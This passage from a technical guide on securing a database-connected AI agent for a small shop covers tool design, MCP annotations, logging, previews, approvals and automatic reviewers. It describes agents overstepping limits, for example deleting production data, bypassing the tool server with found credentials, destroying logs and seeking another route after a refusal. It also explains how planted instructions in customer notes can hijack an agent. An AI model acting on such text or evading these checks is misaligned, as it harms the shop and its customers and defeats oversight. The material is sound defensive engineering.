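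So removing one dangerous tool protects the shop's data only if no remaining tool can do the same thing. The figures describe what agents could do in particular versions of these products, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often agents would do it. They may also have missed some routes, so the agents may be able to do more than the figures suggest.

### A general SQL tool or a narrow one

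A tool that accepts any SQL statement can do everything its role permits. A narrow tool contains a statement that a developer wrote in advance. The shop's `cancel_order` tool might contain this one:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id = $1 AND status IN ('new', 'packed');`

The model supplies only the order number. The database puts it in place of `$1` and treats it as a value, never as SQL. One call can cancel at most one order, and the agent can't leave out the `WHERE` clause, change another table or cancel an order that has already shipped. It can still pick the wrong order or call the tool 300 times.

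The row-level policy shown earlier stops `shop_agent` from setting an order's status to "cancelled", so this tool needs its own role, such as `order_canceller`. An advantage of narrow tools is that they can have separate roles, whereas a general SQL tool covering all of the agent's work would need one role with all the permissions combined.

`cancel_order` is less flexible than the general tool. Suppose a supplier recalls the blue mug and the manager wants to cancel the 60 open orders that include it. The agent can do this in one statement with the general tool, but with `cancel_order` it has to find the 60 order numbers and make 60 calls. Each call commits separately, so a failure halfway leaves 30 orders cancelled and 30 open. If the manager also wants a note on each order, a developer has to write another tool first.

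*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for an assistant that organises files. Limiting the assistant to predefined commands shifts most of the work to the people who design them. Giving it a full command line lets it attempt any task, but it might accidentally delete many files, even without an attacker.

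A reasonable compromise for the shop is to give the agent a general tool for reading, under a role that can't change anything, and narrow tools for writing. A developer could handle recalls with a tool that takes up to 100 order numbers and cancels them in one transaction. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes a comparable split in GitHub's system for automated agents, where the MCP server can only read and a separate job with its own permissions does the writing. The foundation also notes that an identifier in a request doesn't prove the caller may act on it. If customers could talk to the shop's agent too, `cancel_order` would have to check that order 42 belongs to the customer asking.

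### How an MCP server lists and labels its tools

To list an MCP server's tools, a host sends it a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, which the host passes to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, allows the list to depend on the credential sent with the request, so a server can leave out tools the caller has no permission to use. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the list can no longer differ between connections since the July 2026 revision. An operator who wants the agent to see a shorter list than a developer sees must therefore give the two different credentials. The server must also refuse calls to the tools it leaves out, because a program that knows a tool's name can call it without having seen the list.

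A server can attach labels, called annotations, to each tool. Four of them describe its behaviour.

| Label | What it tells the host | What the host should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | It can write |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something | They can |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating a call has no further effect | Repeating may change something again |
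| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside systems or people | It does |

A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes rows, so the specification requires hosts to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March 2026 post about annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project writes, "They aren't enforcement," and refers anyone who needs a guarantee to network controls or sandboxing.

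Even an accurate label may give the host little information, because a tool that can run any SQL must have the same label for a harmless `SELECT` and for `DROP TABLE`. The group working on Model Context Protocol annotations lists labels that vary by call among its open questions.

Hosts also make little use of the labels they get. According to the March post, hosts most often use the labels to prompt for confirmation. But *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 open-source hosts and developer kits, and in 39 of them a "destructive" label changed nothing. Of those 39, the programs that asked for approval would have asked without the label, and the rest ignored it. A false "read-only" label could do more harm, since at least two of the hosts use it to decide whether to skip the approval prompt.

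*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 122 of the 194 sampled servers with tools labelled none of their tools, and the other 72 labelled all of them.

Some developers add a `confirm` parameter that the model has to set to true before the tool will act. Yao and colleagues tried this with a tool for deleting notes. In five of the programs they tested, the user asked to delete a note, and the model set `confirm` to true and deleted it without anyone having confirmed the deletion.

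### An audit of the shop agent's tools

Suppose the shop's agent answers questions about orders, marks them as packed or shipped, and cancels them when the manager asks. A developer has connected it to eight tools over the past few months, and the administrator is now checking which it should keep.

| Tool | Identity it runs under | Worst single call | Can anyone undo it? | Does the task need it? | Decision |
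|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_query` | `shop_reader`, which can read listed tables | Reads every customer's name and orders | No, once the data has left the shop | Yes | Keep |
| `set_order_status` | `shop_agent` | Marks the wrong order as shipped | Yes, if someone notices | Yes | Keep |
| `cancel_order` | `order_canceller` | Cancels the wrong order and triggers a refund | The status yes, the refund perhaps not | Yes | Keep, with a daily limit |
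| `email_customer` | The shop's mail account | Sends one customer another's details | No | Partly | Let it write drafts only |
| `run_sql` | The migration tool's login, which owns the tables | Drops a table | Only from a backup | No | Remove |
| `run_command` | The developer's account on her computer | Anything her saved credentials allow | Assume not | No | Remove |
| `manage_hosting` | Account-wide hosting token | Deletes the production disk | Only if a copy exists elsewhere | No | Remove and revoke the token |
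| `set_backup_retention` | The backup service's administrator key | Deletes nearly all the backups | Probably not | No | Remove |

With a general tool such as `run_sql`, the agent can do anything the credential permits. A narrow tool limits it to what the developer's code permits, as long as the agent can't get hold of the credential and use it some other way. Removing `manage_hosting` from the list would achieve little if the token stayed in a file that `run_command` could open. So after making her decisions, the administrator should go back over the worst outcomes and check, as Chen and colleagues do, whether the agent could cause any of them with the remaining tools.

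The administrator also has to consider the tools together. The Model Context Protocol project's post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. The shop's agent would have all three if it could read customers' records, read their messages and send email, so she lets `email_customer` write drafts but leaves sending to staff.

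A team that connects several servers may have to fill in a long table. The typical server in the random sample offered 8 tools, but about one in twenty offered 46 or more, and one offered 300. A server's developer can also add tools later, so the administrator has to repeat the audit whenever the list changes.

### How stored text can act as an instruction

A customer types a note into the shop's support form, and the shop saves it in a table. Later the manager asks the agent to summarise recent notes. The tool returns the customer's note, and the host adds it to the model's input, which already contains the manager's request. A model can usually distinguish the request from the data by context, but nothing forces it to keep them separate. If the note is worded as a command, the model may carry it out with whatever tools it has at the time, as some of Kaya and colleagues' agents did.

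The database can't detect this attack, which researchers call prompt injection, because the customer had permission to write a note, the agent had permission to read it, and the agent sends the resulting statement under its own role. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's kind of language model can be reliably guaranteed to resist it. They propose designing agents so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action.

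In the simplest design, the model receives only the manager's request and picks from a list of prepared actions, such as `cancel_order` with the number 42. The result goes to the manager and never back to the model, so a planted note can't reach it. But the agent also can't do anything that depends on those results, such as summarising the notes.

In a looser design, the model chooses all its tool calls before it reads any data. If the manager asks for a summary of the notes, the plan contains no deletion, and a note can't add one. But if she asks the agent to read the latest note and cancel the order it mentions, a planted note can still supply the wrong order number. The agent also can't change its plan when a step turns up something unexpected.

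Two models can also split the work. One plans and calls the tools but never receives the notes. The other reads the notes but has no tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as an order number. A program between the two checks the answer and passes it on. The order number may still be wrong, but the program can reject it if the order doesn't belong to the customer who wrote the note.

For an agent that queries databases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having ordinary code process the rows so that no model reads them. The agent then can't look at a result, see that its query was wrong and try again. None of these designs prevents a misreading, because the model that chooses the writes always receives the manager's own request.

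### Blocking writes after an untrusted read

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a framework that lets the agent read untrusted text but then restricts what it can do. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator's rules apply whatever the agent decides. Each tool gets five labels. Three describe what the tool acts on, its type of action (read, write or execute), and how sensitive the operation is. The other two classify the data it returns as trusted or unfiltered, and as general or personal. Unlike MCP's annotations, these labels feed a program that can block the call.

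SEAgent builds a graph of how information flows between tools as the agent works. Before each call, it checks the graph against a set of rules that determine whether to block the call, allow it or ask the user. One rule blocks a write of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered data from an external source has reached the agent. After each request, SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's working text. If the agent later reuses something from an earlier request, SEAgent restores the links to where it came from.

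Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two standard collections of attacks, and none succeeded. In one of the collections, 39% of attacks succeeded against an agent without protection. SEAgent wrongly blocked two of 214 ordinary tasks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. With SEAgent, the share of correct tool calls rose from 70% to 75% on tasks that needed one tool but fell from 79% to 71% on tasks that needed two.

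These results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people then checked. Somebody at the shop might label the support-notes tool as local because the notes are in the shop's own database, and the rule about external sources would then not apply. A general tool such as `run_query` is harder to label, because one label has to cover both the product list and the customers' notes. The administrator could solve this by removing the notes table from `shop_reader` and providing a separate tool, labelled unfiltered, for reading notes. The agent could then no longer read a complaint and correct the order in the same request without approval.

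SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers, whereas PostgreSQL refuses any operation that nobody has granted. Ji and colleagues assume that agents overstep only when hostile text prompts them to. If an agent has read nothing from outside but misreads the manager's instructions and cancels the wrong orders, it would break none of the rules in their tests.

### What to record about each call

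When an order is wrong, someone has to find out whether the agent changed it and why. The MCP specification doesn't define what the host's log should contain. For a tool that changes a database, a useful record has these fields.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Call number and time | 7f3a, October 7, 2026, 14:02:11 |
| Request text | "Mark order 42 as shipped" |
| Statement | `UPDATE orders SET status = $1 WHERE id = $2` |
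| Parameters | `'shipped'`, `42` |
| Identity | The manager's account, and the role `support_agent_production` |
| Environment | Production |
| Rows changed | 1 (status was "packed") |
| Approval | None required |
| Result | Committed |

The log should include both the request text and the database statement, because a misreading shows only when the two are compared. If the log contained only the statement for order 43, nobody could tell whether the manager had typed the wrong number or the agent had misread it. The tool server should log the environment it reads from the open connection, since a settings file or the agent's own description may be wrong. If somebody approved the call, the record should include her name and the exact text she saw, which may have been a summary that left out the important part. The record should also include the number of rows affected, even when it is zero,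 because the agent may not have noticed that nothing changed.

The recorded result of a call needs a third value, "unknown", besides success and failure. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, separate what happened in the outside system from what the agent's software observed, which may be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". If the connection breaks just after the database commits a new order, the order exists but the agent sees only a timeout. Retrying would then create a duplicate order, while assuming success would leave the customer with no order if the connection had broken before the commit. An agent that responds to a timeout by issuing a refund might refund a payment that never went through.

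Trofimov and Novikov conclude that better retry logic can't solve this alone, because the tool has to offer a way to find out what happened. The shop's tool for new orders could accept the call number and store it in a column with a uniqueness constraint. The database would then reject a second order with the same number, as long as the agent's software reuses the number when it retries.

### Matching the transcript with the database's log

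The agent's transcript, the host's record of the conversation and tool calls, contains the request but only the agent's side of the outcome. The database's log shows which statements arrived, but it doesn't contain the manager's words. To connect the two, the tool server can put the call number into each statement as a comment:

`/* call 7f3a */ UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 42;`

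A program can then compare the two records every day. A write that appears only in the transcript may never have reached the database, or it may have gone to a different one, such as production instead of staging. A write that appears only in the database's log, under the agent's login, bypassed the tool server. The agent may have found the password and connected from the command line. If it used an administrator's password, the write will appear under the administrator's login, so the program has to check those logins too.

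PostgreSQL can be configured with `log_statement = 'mod'` to log statements that change data or structure, but this setting identifies them by statement type. If `cancel_order` is a database function and the tool server calls it with `SELECT cancel_order(42)`, PostgreSQL treats the call as a read and doesn't log it. Setting `log_statement` to `'all'` logs the call too, but makes the log much larger. Neither setting records how many rows changed, so the tool server has to save the count that PostgreSQL returns.

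Database logs don't record calls to the hosting API. If an agent deletes the disk through that API, the database log may stop or disappear with the disk. The administrator also needs the hosting company's activity log, and she should check that it identifies which token made each request.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent can destroy the record of its own actions by accident. If someone asks it to free disk space, it might delete old logs. The July reset would have erased a log table inside the production database along with everything else. If the tool server writes a log entry in the same transaction as the change, and the change is refused or fails, the rollback removes the log entry too.

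The shop should therefore send its records to a separate server, using a credential that can add entries but can't alter or delete them. In PostgreSQL, a role with only the `INSERT` privilege on the log table is enough. The tool server should hold this credential and run on a machine where the agent has no command-line access. Otherwise, the agent could add false entries.

The tool server should log each call before making it, then log the reply when it arrives. If the server crashes in between, the log will show a call with no reply, which means the result is unknown and someone should check the table. The server can also refuse to make a write call that it can't log first. The agent then can't change the database while the log server is down, which a shop may accept for cancellations but not for marking orders as packed.

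These records will contain customers' details and occasionally a password that someone typed into a statement, so the shop has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. They will also contain any instruction that a customer planted in a note. An agent that reads the log to investigate a fault can act on that instruction, so the tool that reads the log needs the same "unfiltered" label as the one that reads the notes.

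## Checks before the change is final: questions, previews and approvals

A log of tool calls shows a mistake only after the database has changed. A shop can stop some mistakes while the change is still a proposal. The agent can ask the manager what she means, its tools can preview the change, and a person or a second program can approve or refuse it.

A clarifying question can reveal that the agent misread a request. A preview can reveal that too, as well as faulty SQL that the agent wrote for a request it understood. Approval could in principle stop any action, including one that nobody asked for or one prompted by a planted note, but only if the approver notices the problem.

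### Noticing that a request is ambiguous

An agent has to notice that a request is ambiguous before it can ask a useful question about it. The agents that Bao and colleagues tested often failed to notice or went ahead anyway. Three research systems therefore search for other interpretations as a separate step. These systems are designed for answering questions, where the SQL only reads data, so a team would have to adapt them for writes.

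*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has a language model check the request for seven kinds of ambiguity, using a list of definitions and examples. For each ambiguous phrase, the user gets a multiple-choice question, which they can skip or answer in their own words. The system rewrites the request using the answers and checks the new version for further ambiguities. This suits people who can't read SQL. But the paper describes a demonstration with 40 ambiguous questions, and it doesn't report how often the system misses an ambiguity or asks about one that makes no difference.

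Yin and colleagues designed their system to avoid needless questions. One model call proposes the most likely reading of the request. A second call receives that reading and must find a different one that the wording also supports. This step repeats until it finds nothing new or there are five readings. The system then writes and runs SQL for each reading, and drops any whose result matches another's. The question to the user includes each reading's results.

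The test used 440 questions, 131 of them ambiguous. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only the tables' structure in the prompt, the system found 76% of the expected results on average, compared with 61% from simply asking the same model for several readings. It produced exactly the right set of readings for 204 of the 440 questions. Each question took about 40 seconds.

A false alarm means the user has to answer one extra question, while a missed ambiguity can produce a wrong answer that nobody notices. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest accepting less certain alternatives where missing an ambiguity would be harmful. This matters even more for writes, because an agent that misses an ambiguity could delete 800 orders.

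Running each candidate deletion would delete the rows, so the agent has to replace each `DELETE` with a `SELECT` that has the same condition, or run the `DELETE` in a transaction and roll it back. For "Delete the old cancelled orders," the three candidates would match 400, 520 and 1,200 rows, and the agent could then ask the manager which she means.

Two readings of a request can also give the same result today but different results once someone corrects the data. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives the example of three completed orders worth $100 together and a pending order with no recorded amount. Revenue is $100 whether or not it includes the pending order. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, revenue is $150 with the pending order and $100 without it.

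AskWise runs each reading of the request on several possible corrections of the data. It asks about a choice only after finding two runs that differ in that choice alone and give different answers, and it stops once all the remaining combinations agree. In a simulation of 120 sales tasks, each with four unresolved choices, asking about all four every time made 79% of the questions irrelevant to the answer. The version of AskWise that ran the fewest queries asked an average of 0.84 questions per run and always reached the right answer. However, the simulated user was truthful, and the right combination was always among the candidates.

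In a separate test of 1,206 pairs of rival queries, 424 pairs returned the same results until the researchers swapped two values in a column. The swaps were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often real corrections would have this effect. A single deletion affects only the rows present when it runs, so Yin and colleagues' test on today's data is enough. The problem Liang and colleagues describe would affect a clean-up that runs every night.

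Questions about wording would probably not have saved PocketOS's database, because nobody had asked for a deletion whose meaning the agent could check.

### Choosing the question

If a request has three readings, the agent can list them all in one question. With four ambiguities there may be 16 readings, and the agent has to choose what to ask first. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that chooses the question that reduces uncertainty most on average.

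They measure uncertainty as entropy. If the readings have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero when one reading is certain and one bit when there are two equally likely readings. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose the shop's agent gives a probability of 0.5 to the orders cancelled over a year ago, 0.3 to the cancelled orders placed over a year ago, and 0.2 to all cancelled orders. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322, or about 1.49 bits. The table compares two yes-or-no questions.

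| Question to the manager | Chance of "yes" | Entropy after "yes" | Entropy after "no" | Expected entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only orders that customers cancelled over a year ago?" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.485 | 1.00 |
| "All cancelled orders, however recent?" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.954 | 0.764 | 0.72 |

The first question is better because it splits the probability evenly. If the manager answers "no", the remaining two readings have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent needs a second question to separate them. A single question listing all three readings would gain the full 1.49 bits.

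After each answer, Qiu and colleagues' system discards the readings that don't fit, rescales the remaining probabilities and repeats. It stops when one reading is likely enough or no choices remain. The calculation's reliability depends on the probabilities, which the model supplies. If the model didn't generate the reading the manager intended, a question with a high gain may just make the agent confident of a wrong reading quickly.

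Information gain also treats all mistakes as equally serious. That is reasonable for a query, which the manager can repeat, but for a write, the size of any irreversible loss should also count. If the agent ran the widest deletion immediately, it would wrongly delete 800 orders with probability 0.5 and 680 with probability 0.3, an average of 604. The narrowest deletion would wrongly delete none, so if the environment is clear, the agent could delete those 400 orders and ask only about the rest.

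The two measures can conflict. Suppose the conversation so far makes the agent 95% sure that the manager means all 1,200 orders, with a 5% chance that she means only the 400. Asking would gain only 0.29 bits of information, and a system that stops asking questions at 90% confidence would go ahead. But in one such case in twenty it would delete 800 orders she wanted to keep, an average of 40 per request. Asking whether to sort a report by date or by customer gains a full bit if both are equally likely, although a wrong guess would waste only a few seconds of the manager's time. An agent with write access should ask which orders she means but could skip the question about sorting.

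### Previewing a change

A preview reports what a statement would change before the change is final. In PostgreSQL, the tool server can produce one by running the statement inside a transaction:

`BEGIN;`

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled' AND placed_on < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '1 year' RETURNING id, placed_on, cancelled_on;`

PostgreSQL returns the deleted rows and the count, `DELETE 520`, while other users still see every order. The server shows the manager the count and some of the rows. It then sends `COMMIT` if she accepts the change and `ROLLBACK` if she doesn't. The agent should not be able to send the `COMMIT` itself, since it could then skip her approval.

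The row count makes a missing `WHERE` clause obvious. It helps less when the agent misreads the request, since a manager whose request covers only 400 orders may not know that 520 is too many. If the agent marks order 43 as shipped instead of order 42, the count is one either way, so she has to see which row it changed to catch the mistake.

A small sample can also miss the rows that matter. If the server shows five of the 520 orders at random, there is about a 27% chance that none comes from the 120 she wanted to keep. Grouping the rows would be better, such as "400 cancelled over a year ago, 120 cancelled more recently," with examples of each. The agent can find useful groups by comparing the rows that different readings of the instruction would delete.

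Previews can also help outside the database. At DataTalks.Club, a list of what `terraform destroy` was about to remove would probably have included the course platform's database, and Grigorev might well have noticed it.

### What a preview misses

A rollback restores only what the transaction changed in the database. If the statement also causes a program to email customers or request a refund, the rollback can't reverse that. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes services that can hold a draft for inspection from those whose effects a program can check only afterwards. For a card refund, the server could show the manager the amount and recipient before sending the request, but it couldn't test what the payment company would do with it.

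Some database changes can't be previewed this way either. MySQL commits the open transaction before running a statement that changes a table's structure, so previewing a dropped column would actually drop it. In PostgreSQL, a developer can set some triggers and constraints to run only at commit, after the manager has seen the preview. Zhang and colleagues run `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` to make them run earlier.

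Another difficulty is that PostgreSQL keeps the 520 deleted rows locked while the transaction is open. If the manager takes 20 minutes to answer, a program that tries to update one of those orders may wait that long. Zhang and colleagues' system locks whole tables, 11 to 13 of them in its main PostgreSQL tests, from before it reads the data until it commits or rolls back. That may be acceptable when a program checks the result in milliseconds, but a shop can't keep its tables locked while it waits for a person to answer.

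The server can avoid long locks by rolling the preview back immediately and running the statement again after approval. A preview on a database branch also avoids them. Either way, the data may change between the preview and the final run. If the manager sees the preview in the evening and approves it the next morning, `CURRENT_DATE` has moved forward a day and the statement might delete 523 orders. To prevent this, the server can save the 520 order numbers and delete only the listed orders that still meet the condition. If the count is no longer 520, it should roll back and produce a new preview.

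### Approving a request, a statement or a result

A manager who clicks "Approve" may be agreeing to a task, a piece of SQL or a new state of the database, and she can catch different mistakes in each case.

| What she approves | What the screen shows | What she can catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | "Delete the old cancelled orders?" | A task she never asked for | The agent misreads "old" |
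| The statement | The full `DELETE` | A wrong table or condition, if she reads SQL | The connection leads to production, or a trigger makes further changes |
| The resulting state | "In production, 520 orders and their order lines will be gone. Nothing else will change." | Wrong rows and extra changes in the database | Effects outside the database |

Showing the database's state after the change gives the reviewer the most to judge, but it takes the most work because the server has to run the change, as in a preview, and check more than the table that the statement names.

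Any approval should apply to one change and expire after use. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that approves a payment to a supplier and then blocks the supplier before the payment goes out. They also tested a program that got approval to mark an invoice as paid and then tried to use it to mark the invoice as cancelled. Their system refused in all 20 runs. When they removed the link between the approval and the specific change, the wrong change went through in all 20.

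### Approved statements with unapproved effects

In the main example of *Beyond Approved Actions*, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The agent sends exactly that `UPDATE`, and the database reports success, but the `UPDATE` also fires a trigger that inserts a notification nobody approved.

The paper's system, EffectMatch, begins with a list of permitted changes. The list comes from the person or the application, never from the agent, which could otherwise approve its own mistakes. EffectMatch runs the agent's statement in an open transaction and records every write to a fixed set of tables, including writes by triggers. It then compares the recorded changes with the list, commits if they match exactly, and otherwise rolls everything back. It also saves the decision so that later steps don't proceed as if a rolled-back change had succeeded.

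Zhang and colleagues tried this on three PostgreSQL tasks, one of which was importing 200 customers. They left the SQL unchanged and used triggers to introduce faults. They compared the approach with an ordinary transaction and with a program that checked the SQL against rules. Each cell in the table covers nine runs, three per task.

| Runs committed | Ordinary transaction | Rules applied to the SQL | EffectMatch |
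|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hidden extra write | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Missing row | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Altered value | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The rules failed because the SQL contained nothing wrong. When the researchers put an unapproved write explicitly in the SQL, the same rules rejected it in all nine runs. On twelve business tasks, such as cancelling part of an order, EffectMatch also rejected all 117 runs with an incorrect result. One of the faults raised a refund from 35 to 36. With the comparison step switched off, EffectMatch accepted all 117.

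More careful reading can't solve this. A further test used 38 pairs of cases. In each pair, one case had a hidden effect and the other didn't, but the information available beforehand was identical. A reviewer who judges only that information has to treat both cases alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the reviewer, allowed eight pairs and held back 30. It therefore stopped 30 hidden effects but also held up 30 harmless changes.

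The counts show that the mechanism works, but not how often triggers cause trouble, because the researchers introduced every fault themselves. In another 108 episodes with live agents, the agent's proposed result was always correct. These runs suggest that EffectMatch lets correct results through, though three initially saved nothing because the agent hadn't called the tool that finished the task.

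EffectMatch also needs someone to specify the right result in advance. For a routine operation such as cancelling an order, a developer can write a rule that calculates the result. For "Delete the old cancelled orders," somebody first has to decide what "old" means. If that person decides wrongly, EffectMatch will commit a wrong deletion that matches the specification. The researchers wrote their specifications by hand and left out 18 of the 21 database tasks in the collection they drew on, including several that asked for new triggers or permissions.

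A simpler option for a small shop is to count the rows in related tables before and after the change, inside the same transaction. A mismatch would reveal an extra notification or unexpectedly deleted order lines, but row counts wouldn't detect an altered value.

### How carefully people approve

Approval protects the data only if people read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them.

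A better test of approval prompts is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

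The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automatic reviewer. An administrator looking at her own production database might do much better. But the stakes were equally low throughout the test, so they don't easily explain the decline.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the risk doesn't seem to be enough to ensure close review. However, these are developers' own accounts, and the type of action may have been as harmless as reading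 a file.

People may also stop reading because the prompts tell them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. Some reports fall into both groups. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

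*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If so, software that stops asking about deletions because the manager has approved ten of them may be treating her tiredness as consent. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal, so a manager who refuses a `DELETE` should say whether she objects to that statement or to removing the orders at all.

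### Automatic reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer, a language model that checks actions before the agent carries them out. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first flagged. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow a bad action, or the tools' results, which might contain planted instructions.

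In database work, a reviewer built this way would see the text of the `DELETE` but not that it removes 520 orders, because a preview's row count is a tool result. A developer would have to supply the count separately.

The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

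*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, tested the reviewer on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate, which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives as 81% across 128 scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer doesn't check. An agent could therefore rewrite a migration file, and the reviewer would check the migration only when the agent ran it. Anthropic has improved the reviewer since publishing the 17% figure, so the current miss rate may be lower.

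The automatic reviewer missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, 17% of real cases of overstepping and 81% of actions in scenarios built around ambiguity. The tests aren't strictly comparable, but it makes sense that the reviewer misses more when a request is unclear, because it has to interpret the same sentence as the agent and can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous. An automatic reviewer is a poor substitute for asking the manager which orders she means.

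Automatic review may be more useful against planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned a test in which attackers hid instructions in material that agents would read. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when OpenAI's Codex ran with full access, and in 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Against three Claude models, 0.09% of attacks succeeded without Anthropic's reviewer and none succeeded with it, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves.

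Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. A model graded the sessions, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

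### Every write, or only the dangerous ones

The case for requesting approval rarely is that reviewers' attention runs out, so more requests can mean less protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary reviewers of the same agent. One gets five requests and reads each carefully. The other has already approved hundreds of routine actions when a malicious one arrives, and approves that too.

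The argument for requiring approval of every write is that nobody can reliably tell beforehand which ones are dangerous. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A change to one row can send a large refund to the wrong account, and an agent can stay under a per-write size limit while cancelling 300 orders one at a time.

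The dispute matters less for an agent that makes five writes a day, since the manager can read them all. For an agent that makes hundreds, the answer depends on how much better people review when they see fewer prompts, and on how well software can sort the writes.

Anthropic's experiment gives limited support for asking less often. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, so showing fewer prompts without changing their content would probably leave most bad changes unnoticed. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests, which suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they see a danger.

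With a database, unlike a general command line, the tool server can run the change in a transaction and count the affected rows before deciding whether to ask, so it doesn't have to guess from the wording of a command. It can also keep a daily total for each agent, which would catch the 300 separate cancellations.

This favours requiring approval only for large or irreversible writes in a busy shop, as long as narrow tools and permissions limit the rest. The agent could mark a single order as shipped without approval, leaving a log entry. Deletions, refunds, structural changes and anything that affects more than, say, 20 rows would wait for the manager, who would see the resulting state before approving them. If the server couldn't work out the effects in advance, it would request approval. The agent would still occasionally mark the wrong order as shipped, and the shop would have to accept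 and correct such mistakes.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) examines a different compromise, in which people without a software background write plain-language rules about the consequences they will accept. The software applies these rules to later actions and may still ask the user to decide. A manager could write, "Ask me before deleting any order less than two years old." She would get fewer prompts, but a model can misread a rule just as it can misread a request. A row-level policy in the database would enforce a rule this definite more reliably.

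The manager should know whether she could undo any write she is asked to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that vendors show this in the permission prompt. For the shop, a line such as "Last backup: 2 a.m. Later orders can be recovered from the change archive" would help her more than the word "destructive," provided the server has checked that the backup and the archive exist.

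## What limits the damage and what can be undone

Once an agent has committed a wrong deletion, approvals and permissions can no longer help. Recovery then depends on an older copy of the rows, kept somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

### What a restore brings back and what it loses

Point-in-time recovery requires a backup and a log of every change made since the backup. The administrator restores the backup, then replays the log, and must stop just before the mistake to avoid repeating it.

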